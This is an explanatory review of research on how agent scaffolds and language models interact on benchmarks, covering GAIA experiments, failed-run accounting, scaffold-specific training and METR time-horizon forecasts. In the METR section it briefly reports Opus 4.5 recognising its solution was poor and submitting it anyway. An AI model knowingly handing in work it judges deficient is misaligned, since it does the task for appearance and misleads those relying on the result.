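With more than two models, analysts compare each model-scaffold pairing with averages. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a model's effect as its mean score across all scaffolds and repeated runs, minus the overall mean, and defines a scaffold's effect in the same way. The interaction is the part of a pairing's average score that the overall mean and these two effects do not explain. Its value depends on which other models are in the study. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, one model scored 4.6 points higher than expected in a scaffold called Goose. Leaving out a different model reduced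 that figure to 1.9.

### Starace's experiment on GAIA

Starace's comparison on GAIA, published in June 2026, set out to measure interactions directly. GAIA's questions have short factual answers that an assistant can reach by searching the web, reading files and calculating. Starace preregistered four hypotheses, which means lodging them publicly in advance so that the results cannot influence the choice of tests. The experiment used three scaffolds:

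- ReAct, the loop of thoughts, actions and observations
- planner-actor-rater, in which a planner writes a short plan, an actor carries it out with tools, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason
- planner-then-executor, which plans once and has no rater

Planner-actor-rater resembles METR's Triframe, but its rater judges answers rather than candidate commands.

Starace ran five models in each scaffold, all with extended reasoning switched off: Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic (in descending order of capability), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from Google, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Each of the 15 model-scaffold pairs made three attempts at 139 questions, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2, for 6,255 runs in total. Of these, 5,907 finished, and a fault in Anthropic's service ended 314 of the other 348. The table gives scores with those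 314 runs counted as failures, followed in brackets by scores that leave them out.

| Model and level | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Level 1 | 83.0% | 76.1% (80.7%) | 70.4% (83.6%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, Level 1 | 66.0% | 73.0% (78.9%) | 73.0% (79.5%) |
| Haiku 4.5, Level 1 | 45.9% | 45.9% (48.3%) | 22.6% (23.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Level 1 | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
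| GPT-5.5, Level 1 | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| Opus 4.7, Level 2 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Sonnet 4.6, Level 2 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Haiku 4.5, Level 2 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Level 2 | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Level 2 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The four hypotheses fared as follows.

1. Starace predicted that the best and worst scaffolds would differ by at least 10 points for at least one model at Level 1. They differed by 23 points for Haiku, so this held.
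2. The effect of the scaffold would vary between models and would be smaller for more capable ones. The first half held. Starace rejected the second half, because Opus had the largest gap of all at Level 2 once the provider errors were left out.
3. Planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1. At Level 2 it scored higher with every model, but the advantage was clear only for the Claude models. The confidence intervals for Gemini and GPT-5.5 included zero.
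4. Planner-then-executor would help most on questions that come with a document to read. This failed. Of the ten combinations of model and level, one supported the prediction and four contradicted it, and the one in favour disappeared without the provider errors. The test had only 16 questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all of those at Level 2 correctly in ReAct, so planning could not have helped them.

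To test whether scaffolds help some models more than others, Starace fitted two regressions to the log-odds of success. The first gave each scaffold a single effect for all five models, and the second let the effect differ between models. The second fitted far better. The chi-squared statistic for the improvement, with 8 degrees of freedom, was 83 when the provider errors were counted as failures and 122 when they were left out. If each scaffold helped all models equally, a value above 15.5 would occur about 5% of the time. The regression probably overstates its certainty, because it treats a system's three attempts at a question as independent after accounting for the question's difficulty, but both values are far above 15.5.

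The pattern within the Claude family is less certain because it depends on how provider errors are counted. If they are left out, the gap between the best and worst scaffold at Level 1 shrinks as the models get better, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps are 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the most capable model, becomes the most sensitive to the scaffold. If the errors count as failures, the gaps are 23, 7 and 13 at Level 1 and 20, 10 and 14 at Level 2, so Haiku has the largest gap and Sonnet the smallest at both levels. The gap is also a noisy measure. Because it can't be negative, chance differences would put it above zero even if the three scaffolds were equally good.

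### How the 28-point gap depends on failed runs

In Starace's headline result, changing only the scaffold raised Opus's score at Level 2 by 28 points, from 55.8% with ReAct to 83.7% with planner-actor-rater. The gap is 14 points if the runs that hit the provider error count as failures.

Midway through the experiment, Anthropic's service began to return an error code that the company's own client library did not recognise. This ended 314 runs, all of them with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Opus made 258 attempts at Level 2 in planner-actor-rater. It answered 180 correctly and 32 wrongly, lost 43 to this error and lost 3 to other problems. The size of the gap depends on what would have happened in the 43 lost runs:

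| Assumed success rate in the 43 lost runs | Gap over ReAct |
|---|---|
| None would have succeeded | 14 points |
| The same as for Opus in ReAct (56%) | 23 points |
| The same as in the surviving runs (84%) | 28 points |
| All would have succeeded | 31 points |

Leaving out lost runs biases the comparison unless the losses are random. Suppose two scaffolds each solve 90% of 50 easy questions and 40% of 50 hard ones, for a true score of 65%. A fault destroys 40 of one scaffold's hard runs, leaving 45 successes on easy questions and 4 on hard ones, or 49 out of 60. If the lost runs are left out, that scaffold scores 82% and appears 17 points better than the other. If they are counted as failures, it scores 49% and appears 16 points worse.

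The real losses were probably between 14 and 28 points. The service changed its behaviour during the experiment, so the error depended partly on when a run took place, which is unrelated to difficulty. But Starace traced the error to runs in which the software had already cut earlier web addresses from a long context, and long runs tend to be difficult. The loss is therefore more likely to be below 28 points than above it, while 14 points is close to a minimum.

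A third analysis in the paper keeps only the 132 questions that all 15 systems completed, and it gives Opus a gap of 13.7 points. It is not an independent check, because it includes all 5,940 attempts at those questions and still counts the lost runs as failures. Using first attempts alone would be a better check, since all 130 of Opus's provider errors, across both levels and both scaffolds, came in the second and third attempts.

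How the lost runs are counted also affects the second hypothesis. When they count as failures, Opus gains about as much from switching from ReAct to planner-actor-rater as each of the other four models does. The differences are within 0.22 in log-odds, well inside the margin of error. Opus's unusually large benefit from that scaffold appears only when the lost runs are left out. With the lost runs counted as failures, most of the remaining interaction between model and scaffold comes from planner-then-executor, which helped Gemini a great deal and hurt Haiku.

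### The two scaffolds with the same tools

ReAct ran as supplied in the standard version of the benchmark software, with a web browser that keeps its state and no text editor. The other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Comparisons with ReAct, including the 28-point gap, therefore can't separate the effect of the loop's structure from the effect of the tools. The search tool also used each provider's own search service, so the way Anthropic's search works may be the whole reason Claude models gained more from the switch away from ReAct.

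Starace points out that only planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor differ in structure alone. Their difference at Level 2, with lost runs counted as failures, looks like this:

| Model | Planner-actor-rater minus planner-then-executor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +20.2 points | 11.6 to 28.7 |
| Opus 4.7 | +4.3 | −1.6 to 10.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +2.3 | −4.7 to 9.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −4.3 | −8.9 to 0.8 |
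| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −10.9 | −18.6 to −3.5 |

Haiku does better with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor, and Gemini does worse. The interval for each difference excludes zero, and the two differences are 31 points apart. This is the study's best evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on the model. Provider errors cannot explain it, because Gemini had none. Haiku would still do 12 points better with planner-actor-rater if every run it lost to provider errors with that scaffold had failed and every one it lost with planner-then-executor had succeeded.

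The contrast depends largely on two of the five models, and one of them, Haiku, contributes to it partly because it used more computation in one scaffold than in the other. Haiku used about 600,000 tokens per Level 2 question in planner-actor-rater and 290,000 in planner-then-executor, including cached text, so these are not scaffold gains at a fixed budget. Starace also tested only one model each from Google and OpenAI, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a model's family from that of the individual model. GAIA's validation answers are public, and some of the models may have memorised them.

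### Interactions in other experiments

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and repeated many of the runs. Their summary reports that OpenCode trails by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B and leads mini-SWE-agent by 14 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but the first figure comes from 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks and the second from the 45 hardest ones. On the larger set, OpenCode trails mini-SWE-agent by 9.2 points with Qwen and leads it by 1.8 with DeepSeek, so the gap between the two scaffolds still changes by 11 points from one model to the other. A test of whether the gap is the same for all four models on that set gives a p-value below 0.001.

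Most of the other differences were small. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning an unchanged system. Liu and Han found that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on the larger set, averaged over four models. Scaffold and model may therefore interact in only a few pairings.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found a much larger interaction. They tested 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 in several scaffolds, including OpenHands and PI, a minimal scaffold with four tools. Switching from OpenHands to PI lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 57% to 30% and raised GPT-6 Astra's from 49% to 60%. Claude's 8-point lead became a 30-point deficit, an interaction of 38 points. If the four scores are independent, a simple calculation gives a 95% interval of about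 14 to 62 points. The true value is probably towards the lower end, because this is the largest such interaction among the four scaffolds that both models ran in. Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much scores vary between runs.

If a scaffold has a statistically significant effect on one model but not on another, that doesn't establish that the two effects differ. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five scaffolds for compliance with banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each model-scaffold pair. The choice of scaffold had a clear effect on two models (p < 0.001 and p = 0.003), a possible effect on a third (p = 0.07) and no detectable effect on the fourth (p = 0.92). These four tests compare each model's effect with zero. The test that compares the effects with one another (the interaction test) gave p = 0.07, which the paper calls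 suggestive.

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models depend less on their scaffold. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds on one measure, with a rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. When only full credit on a task counted as success, the correlation was +0.16, close to none. *Harness-Bench* covered ten models and Starace's study covered five, too few in either study to support a general rule that newer models will gain less.

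### Proposed causes

Starace suggests that the planning scaffolds may recover better from errors. In planner-actor-rater, the rater can catch a mistake and send the work back. In planner-then-executor, the plan remains in the context after a step fails, so the model can return to it. Starace presents both explanations as untested.

The supporting evidence is the share of runs with a tool error that still ended in a correct answer. Averaged over models at Level 2, this was 38% in ReAct, 57% in planner-actor-rater and 51% in planner-then-executor. The 57% depends heavily on a single Haiku run. The average weights every model with at least one tool error equally, and Haiku's only such run succeeded, so it counted as 100%. For Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 alone, the average was 41% in ReAct and 43% in planner-actor-rater. Opus recovered in 6 of 21 runs with a tool error in ReAct and 5 of 17 in planner-actor-rater,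 both 29%.

Recovery from tool errors could not have produced Opus's gain. Only 15 of its 258 Level 2 runs in ReAct hit a tool error and then failed. Even if all 15 had succeeded, the score would have risen by less than 6 points, and the gain was at least 14. The rater may still help by rejecting wrong or badly formatted answers after runs without tool errors. To test that, an experimenter could keep the planner and actor but have the rater accept every answer.

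Runs on a different set of tasks give some reason to doubt that a second check helps. One scaffold that Li and colleagues used, openJiuwen, asks the model to check every requirement again before it finishes. The request appeared in 54 of 63 Terminal-Bench runs with Kimi K3, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the pairs of runs they compared closely. In one task, the model had to reproduce a game console's video output. It compared two different frames, took the match as proof of success and used the same faulty comparison when it checked again. A rater with its own prompt might do better, but it faces the same problem if it has no independent way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

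The idea that a plan survives a failed step has slightly better support. Opus recovered from tool errors in 10 of 17 runs with planner-then-executor, compared with 6 of 21 with ReAct, although these samples are very small. But this idea does not explain why planner-then-executor roughly halved Haiku's score at Level 1. A weak model may write a bad plan and then follow it, which would fit the results of *More Is Not Always Better* (2026). The paper tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components and found that tool use supplied 70% of the benefit, while planning made results significantly worse. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, every addition to the best scaffold lowered the score, but the direction of this interference reversed with a 70-billion-parameter model. Those models are far weaker than Haiku 4.5, and the paper's own test of Haiku 4.5 found differences no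 larger than noise. Having Haiku and Opus execute each other's plans would show whether plan quality explains the difference.

Floors and ceilings are a third possible explanation. A model that lacks a necessary skill may fail in any scaffold, and a model that already scores near the maximum has little room to improve. Opus scored 83% in ReAct at Level 1, but a ceiling at 100% isn't enough to explain why it gained so little there. Excluding the lost runs, planner-actor-rater added 1.4 to Opus's log-odds at Level 2. The same addition at Level 1 would have raised its score from 83% to 95%, but it scored 81%.

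The highest achievable score on Level 1 may be below 100%. The best Level 1 scores of Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 all fall between 83% and 85%. If no system can answer about 15% of the questions, because of the available tools or errors in the answer key, all three were already near the limit. Comparing the questions each system failed would help to settle this, because all three should fail the same ones if the limit is real.

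Two other causes have more direct evidence. Scaffolds differ in how they handle a problem, and models differ in how often they cause it. PI's shell has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes blocks the run until the deadline. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on more than half of its shell commands in PI, and it achieved its best Terminal-Bench score there. Kimi K3 was less careful, and in one image-editing task it started a program that waited indefinitely for input. In PI, the run received no further output and timed out after 40 minutes. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the shell returned a timeout message after 300 seconds, and the model found the fault and finished the task. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs because the model kept sending an edit command with a missing argument.

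These cases show how an interaction can arise, but not how much of the score difference each default explains. Provider failures cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in PI, and Li and colleagues counted those runs as failed, so part of Kimi's poor result there has the same weakness as Starace's figures.

Liu and Han came closer to a controlled test. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length. This ended 34 of its runs with Qwen3.8-27B, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han raised the limit and reran 73 tasks on which OpenCode had hit it, running each task twice at each setting. Successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076). If the longer limit makes no difference to the remaining tasks, the gain is about 1.5 points on the full set, while OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points. Truncated replies are probably one of several causes of that gap.

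How much a scaffold helps can depend as much on the model's settings as on its weights. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. With 45 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. They still give reason to be cautious about Starace's results, because developers normally run such models with reasoning on, and a model that plans in its own reasoning may benefit less from a separate planner.

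Some interactions between model and scaffold persist across sets of tasks. *Harness-Bench* compared choosing one scaffold for all ten models with choosing one separately for each model, and scored both rules on tasks not used to make the choice. Choosing separately gave more full-credit results in all 20 repetitions. However, it requires earlier scores for each model, so a forecaster cannot use it for a model that does not yet exist.

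## What scaffolds still add once models are trained for agent work

Developers now train models on agent tasks, such as fixing bugs and working in a command shell over many steps. A model that has learned to plan and to test its own work may not need a scaffold that makes it do so. But training can also make the choice of scaffold matter more, because a model trained inside its developer's scaffold may do better in that scaffold than in others.

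### How training can replace part of a scaffold

Take a scaffold that asks for a plan before the first edit. Its gain can disappear in four steps:

1. A model tends to start editing before it has found the cause of a bug. An engineer adds a planning step to the scaffold, and the score rises.
2. The developer collects runs in which a plan led to a correct fix and trains the next model on them. Alternatively, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.
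3. The new model investigates and plans in its own reasoning, whether or not the scaffold asks for a plan.
4. The planning step now repeats work that the model has already done. It costs tokens, and it may hold the model to an early plan that it would otherwise have dropped.

The same can happen to retries, once a model corrects and reruns failed commands without being prompted. It can also happen to output parsing. Early scaffolds extracted commands from ordinary text and prompted the model again when the format was wrong, but developers now train models to write tool calls in a fixed format, so that repair step is needed less often.

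In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) tried the middle steps on a small scale. They had the open-weight model GLM-4.7 plan and then fix bugs inside Claude Code, and they kept the 576 runs that ended in a correct fix. A model fine-tuned on such runs also improved in other scaffolds, which suggests that it had learned more than how to work in Claude Code.

A little arithmetic shows why a gain shrinks and how it can turn negative. Let p be the share of tasks that a model solves in the baseline scaffold. The new scaffold rescues a share r of the failures and spoils a share h of the successes. The scaffold gain is then

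G = (1 − p)r − ph

The table applies this to invented figures.

| Case | p | r | h | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 30% | 2% | 14 points |
| Newer model that fails less often, for the same reasons | 80% | 30% | 2% | 4.4 points |
| Newer model that has learned to plan | 80% | 10% | 2% | 0.4 points |
| The same model, when forced plans mislead it more often | 80% | 10% | 5% | −2 points |

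Any improvement in a model leaves fewer failures for the scaffold to rescue. If the model has been trained to do what the scaffold did, r also falls, because the remaining failures have causes that a planning step can't fix.

### METR's experiment of March 2024

An early METR experiment put gains from training next to gains from scaffolds. In March 2024, METR ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks with a budget of 500,000 tokens each. The tasks included building simple websites, repairing servers, and answering questions from GAIA. METR had built four scaffolds, each more elaborate than the one before:

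- basic: a short prompt, a command shell and Python
- chat: OpenAI's message format and its built-in syntax for calling tools
- all tools: a file editor, a web browser, image input and tools for structured reasoning, with revised prompts
- all tools plus a reward model: eight candidate actions at each step, of which the scaffold runs the one rated highest by a model trained on 8,947 human ratings

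| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | All tools plus reward model | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training added about 25 points, roughly as much as METR saw from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. In log-odds, the increases are 2.1 and 0.36, so post-training contributed about six times as much.

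The 25-point gain from post-training is not a scaffold gain, because post-training changes the weights. But it did make one piece of scaffolding unnecessary within a single model family. METR had to put a worked example of agent behaviour into the prompt for the version without post-training, while the released versions did not need one.

Two well-known public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain software library, did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold when using the same model. METR had adapted both to its own infrastructure, and the LangChain version performed very poorly until METR replaced its handling of long outputs and stalled commands. A gain measured against either scaffold would have looked much larger than 8 points.

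The exact numbers are uncertain. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained model, so 5% may be too low. It also favoured tasks that existing agents could sometimes solve, which tends to exaggerate differences. The reward model roughly doubled the tokens used per step. METR did not run the untrained model in the most elaborate scaffold, so the experiment compares the size of the two gains but can't show whether post-training had reduced what the scaffold added.

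### Parts that developers have removed

More recent evidence comes from developers who removed parts of their scaffolds after a new model arrived. In the clearest case, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, tended to finish its work too early as it neared its context limit, which engineers called "context anxiety". Anthropic's scaffold for long projects handled this with context resets, which stopped the model and started a new session with an empty context and a written handover. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the same scaffold ran with Opus 4.5, released two months later, the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight".

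The resets solved a new problem. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Sonnet 4.5 was the first model it had seen keep track of its own context limit. Cognition used a different remedy, enabling a context of one million tokens but letting the model use only 200,000. A scaffold part can therefore become valuable with one model and useless with the next, which makes its gain almost impossible to extrapolate from older models.

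In March 2026, Anthropic described a similar process with a scaffold that builds whole applications. A planner expanded a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application to look for faults. The engineer first cut the scaffold drastically. The results got worse, and he had trouble telling which parts had mattered, so he began removing one part at a time.

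Opus 4.6 wrote code coherently for more than two hours without having the work divided feature by feature, so that part of the scaffold was unnecessary. The scaffold kept the planner because the generator built less complete applications without one. It also kept the evaluator but ran it at the end of the build. In one music-production program, the evaluator still found that the record button captured no sound and that users could not drag clips along the timeline.

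The evaluator was wasted effort on work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still caught real faults on harder work. The engineer concluded that the space for useful scaffolds moves rather than shrinks as models improve. In the formula above, p rises on old tasks but falls when people set harder ones. Because a benchmark's tasks stay the same, its scores can show a shrinking gain from scaffolds, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, even if scaffolds remain useful on tasks near the limit of what models can do.

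This account is based on one engineer's assessment of a few applications, not on benchmark scores. In one test with Opus 4.5, the full scaffold produced a better result than a single agent but cost over 20 times as much, so the test does not show a gain at a fixed budget.

Prompts have also shrunk. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For instance, the old prompt told the model to write no comments by default because earlier models often wrote bad ones, but this rule was wrong for some code and could contradict the user's instructions. Examples of tool use also limited what the newer models tried.

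The change was much smaller a year earlier. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) found that the system prompt went from 188 lines before the release of Sonnet 4.5 to 169 after it. Some of the removed lines were quick fixes for model mistakes that training seemed to have corrected.

Anthropic moved part of the 80%, its instructions for code review and verification, into separate files that the model opens when it needs them, so not all of the reduction came from models learning to do without the instructions. "No measurable loss" could also include a loss too small for the evaluations to detect.

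In the interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said that Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model. Older models still get the full prompt. Two models tested in the same version of Claude Code may therefore be running in different scaffolds.

Cognition found that a model can take on a scaffold's job without doing it well enough to replace the scaffold. Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes for itself in files without prompting, so Cognition considered dropping part of its memory system. But performance fell when Cognition relied on the model's notes alone. In its notes, the model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and it occasionally used more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

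### Gains that remain on recent models

Experiments with 2026 models still find gains, usually of a few points. *HarnessCompass* (2026) started with a scaffold that had only a command shell and improved it automatically using runs with GPT-5.4. It then froze the scaffold and tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score rose from 70.0% to 73.8%. The gain was 8 points on the tasks that had guided the improvements and 3.4 points on the rest, so the scaffold was partly fitted to particular tasks. Sonnet ran with extended reasoning off, and the gain might be smaller with it on.

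*Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) tested packs of written instructions for coding tasks. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, a pack developed in Claude Code raised the score in the minimal scaffold PI from 43.1% to 50.4%. A pack developed in PI raised the score in Claude Code from 44.8% to 49.6%. Across two benchmarks, packs moved from one scaffold to the other added 3.1 to 7.3 points.

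The content of the instructions probably explains the apparent conflict with Anthropic's decision to delete most of Claude Code's. The packs came from an analysis of recent runs on coding tasks, whereas many of Claude Code's rules corrected the mistakes of models that Anthropic had since replaced.

Using several agents at once can also raise scores. R&D World reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% alone on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 91.9% in an "ultra mode" that hands parts of the work to subagents (further copies of a model). This 3.1-point gain cuts the failure rate by more than a quarter. Subagents normally use extra computation, so the gain may not hold at a fixed compute budget.

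Differences of this size are hard to distinguish from differences in test conditions. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), a chart of scores on the same benchmark, shows OpenAI's figures for three Claude models next to those Anthropic obtained in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% in OpenAI's figures and 82.7% in Anthropic's, and Mythos 5 scored 84.3% and 88.0%. Both gaps are larger than the benefit of ultra mode.

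### Models trained inside one scaffold

Some developers train a model in the same scaffold that they sell. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the model used the same tools, message format and control software that customers use. Whenever the developer changes the product, the model's training environment changes too.

A model trained this way can learn habits that only suit that scaffold, such as which tools to call, how to format their arguments and when to stop. *Orchard* (2026), a project that trains open coding agents, ran into a mild form of this while collecting training data. One of its teacher models, Qwen3.5-397B, occasionally called tools that OpenHands does not have.

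Thangarajah and colleagues measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified using open models that other groups had fine-tuned for coding. The table lists two of these models, both fine-tuned on runs in OpenHands, each below the model it started from.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
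| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench, from Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because most runs contained no usable command. The model writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode cannot parse. A small change to the parser might recover much of the loss.

Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning ties a model to its training scaffold, because the gap between the best and worst scaffold is wider for every fine-tuned model than for its starting model. The table is also consistent with a weaker tie, since most of the benefit of training carried over to Claude Code. Training added 21 points there for SWE-Lego and 19 for the Nebius model, compared with about 24 for each in OpenHands. In mini-SWE-agent, SWE-Lego gained almost 30 points, more than in the scaffold it was trained in.

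The conclusion also depends on whether the gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds is measured in points or log-odds. The gap is 28 points for SERA-32B, another model fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B, and 21 points for Qwen3-32B itself. In log-odds, Qwen3-32B has the larger gap, at 1.5 compared with 1.2. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores are published figures, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the other three scaffolds themselves, so some of the apparent loss may come from differences in set-up.

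Training a model in several scaffolds helps, but its score can still depend on which scaffold it runs in. Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, trained on runs in many formats, scored about 50% in both OpenHands and Claude Code but only 26.2% in OpenCode and 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a small model using several variants of one scaffold. In Claude Code and OpenClaw, which weren't used in training, it beat models trained by rival methods but scored lower than in its original scaffold.

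Large models trained on more varied data seem to depend less on any one scaffold. The technical report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) compares several scaffolds using the same weights, settings and tasks. It finds that performance transferred well and links this to the variety of tools and formats in the training data, though this is the developer's own assessment. Liu and Han's results with the same model partly support this finding, since performance in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent differed widely only on the hardest tasks.

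### METR's tests of Claude Code and Codex

If joint training gave a large advantage, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models should do best in their makers' own tools. METR published a test of this in February 2026, using its time-horizon tasks. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. ReAct and Triframe were METR's general-purpose scaffolds, while Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised their tools for their own models, with long prompts that included, for example, instructions to keep a to-do list.

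Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in about half (50.7%) of METR's bootstrap samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence weakly favoured Triframe. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. The success rate with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of the budget, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens and found that the horizon barely changed.

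The transcripts suggest that the commercial tools did not do better partly because their designers expected a person to check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted it. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, recognised at the last step that its solution was poor and submitted it without trying another approach.

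Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR probably compared each commercial tool with the stronger of its own scaffolds for that model. METR did not test the GPT-5-Codex model, which may suit Codex better, but it doubted that using this model would more than double the time horizon. It also thought that small changes to the commercial tools, such as a prompt not to give up early, might help moderately.

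An earlier comparison was less favorable to Codex, even though it tested a Codex model. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex. The task sets were not identical, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Why no significant difference is not equality

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two scaffolds were equally good. If the data would not be surprising, the scaffolds may be equally good, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows the range of differences consistent with the data.

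Suppose, for illustration, that the standard error in METR's comparison was half a doubling of the horizon. Claude Code's bootstrap share of 50.7% would then give a 95% interval from about half to twice the ReAct horizon. Codex's share of 14.5% would put its estimate about 1.1 standard errors below zero difference, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.4 times the Triframe horizon. The Claude Code interval would barely exclude a doubling of the horizon, which would be a very important gain.

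To show that two scaffolds are practically equal, an analyst has to choose a margin in advance and check that the whole interval lies inside it. A margin of 1.25x in either direction would require a standard error about a third of the one assumed here. That would take roughly nine times as many similar tasks, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

METR's uncertainty about a difference may be smaller than its wide intervals for single models suggest. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and METR points out that it is highly correlated between measurements. METR concluded that the commercial tools did not make a huge difference for these two models, and probably don't for other recent ones.

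### The dispute over METR's scaffolds

Critics argue that METR's trend misses progress in scaffolds. They say that Claude Code and Codex improved a lot during 2025, and that many engineers noticed a jump in what coding agents could do late that year. A chart based on general-purpose scaffolds would miss any part of the jump that came from these tools, and so underestimate the best systems in use.

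METR replies that it has tested the claim repeatedly. Before the February study, it tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Opus 4, and saw no major improvement over its own scaffolds. METR also chooses a scaffold for each new model. According to its page on time horizons, staff first try the model on a small set of development tasks, with scaffold options that include ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and then run the main measurement on a different set of tasks.

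METR's results are fairly good evidence against the criticism for the models it tested, working alone on well-defined tasks, but weaker evidence about everyday use. A tool can save an engineer hours by showing its changes clearly and asking questions at the right moment, even if it doesn't help the model finish longer tasks on its own, so the critics' experience and METR's results could both be accurate.

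METR's tests also don't fully answer the criticism. They changed the model and the version of Claude Code together, from 3.7 Sonnet in an early version to Opus 4.5 in a much later one. Running one model in both versions would show how much Claude Code itself had improved. The cut in Claude Code's prompt came after the February test, so that result may not apply to the current product.

### How a scaffold gain moves a forecast date

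Whether this dispute matters for a forecast depends on how far a missed gain would move the date. Suppose the time horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months. After t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/d), and it reaches a target H* when

t = d × log₂(H*/H₀)

A scaffold that multiplies the horizon by g replaces H₀ with gH₀. The new date is d × log₂(H*/(gH₀)), which is earlier than the old one by

d × log₂(g)

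If a horizon of 10 hours doubles every four months, it reaches 160 hours after four doublings, or 16 months. A scaffold that doubles the horizon to 20 hours leaves three doublings, or 12 months.

| Effect on the horizon (g) | Doubling time of 4 months | Doubling time of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 1.3 months earlier | 2.3 months earlier |
| 1.5x | 2.3 months earlier | 4.1 months earlier |
| 2x | 4 months earlier | 7 months earlier |
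| 4x | 8 months earlier | 14 months earlier |
| 0.5x | 4 months later | 7 months later |

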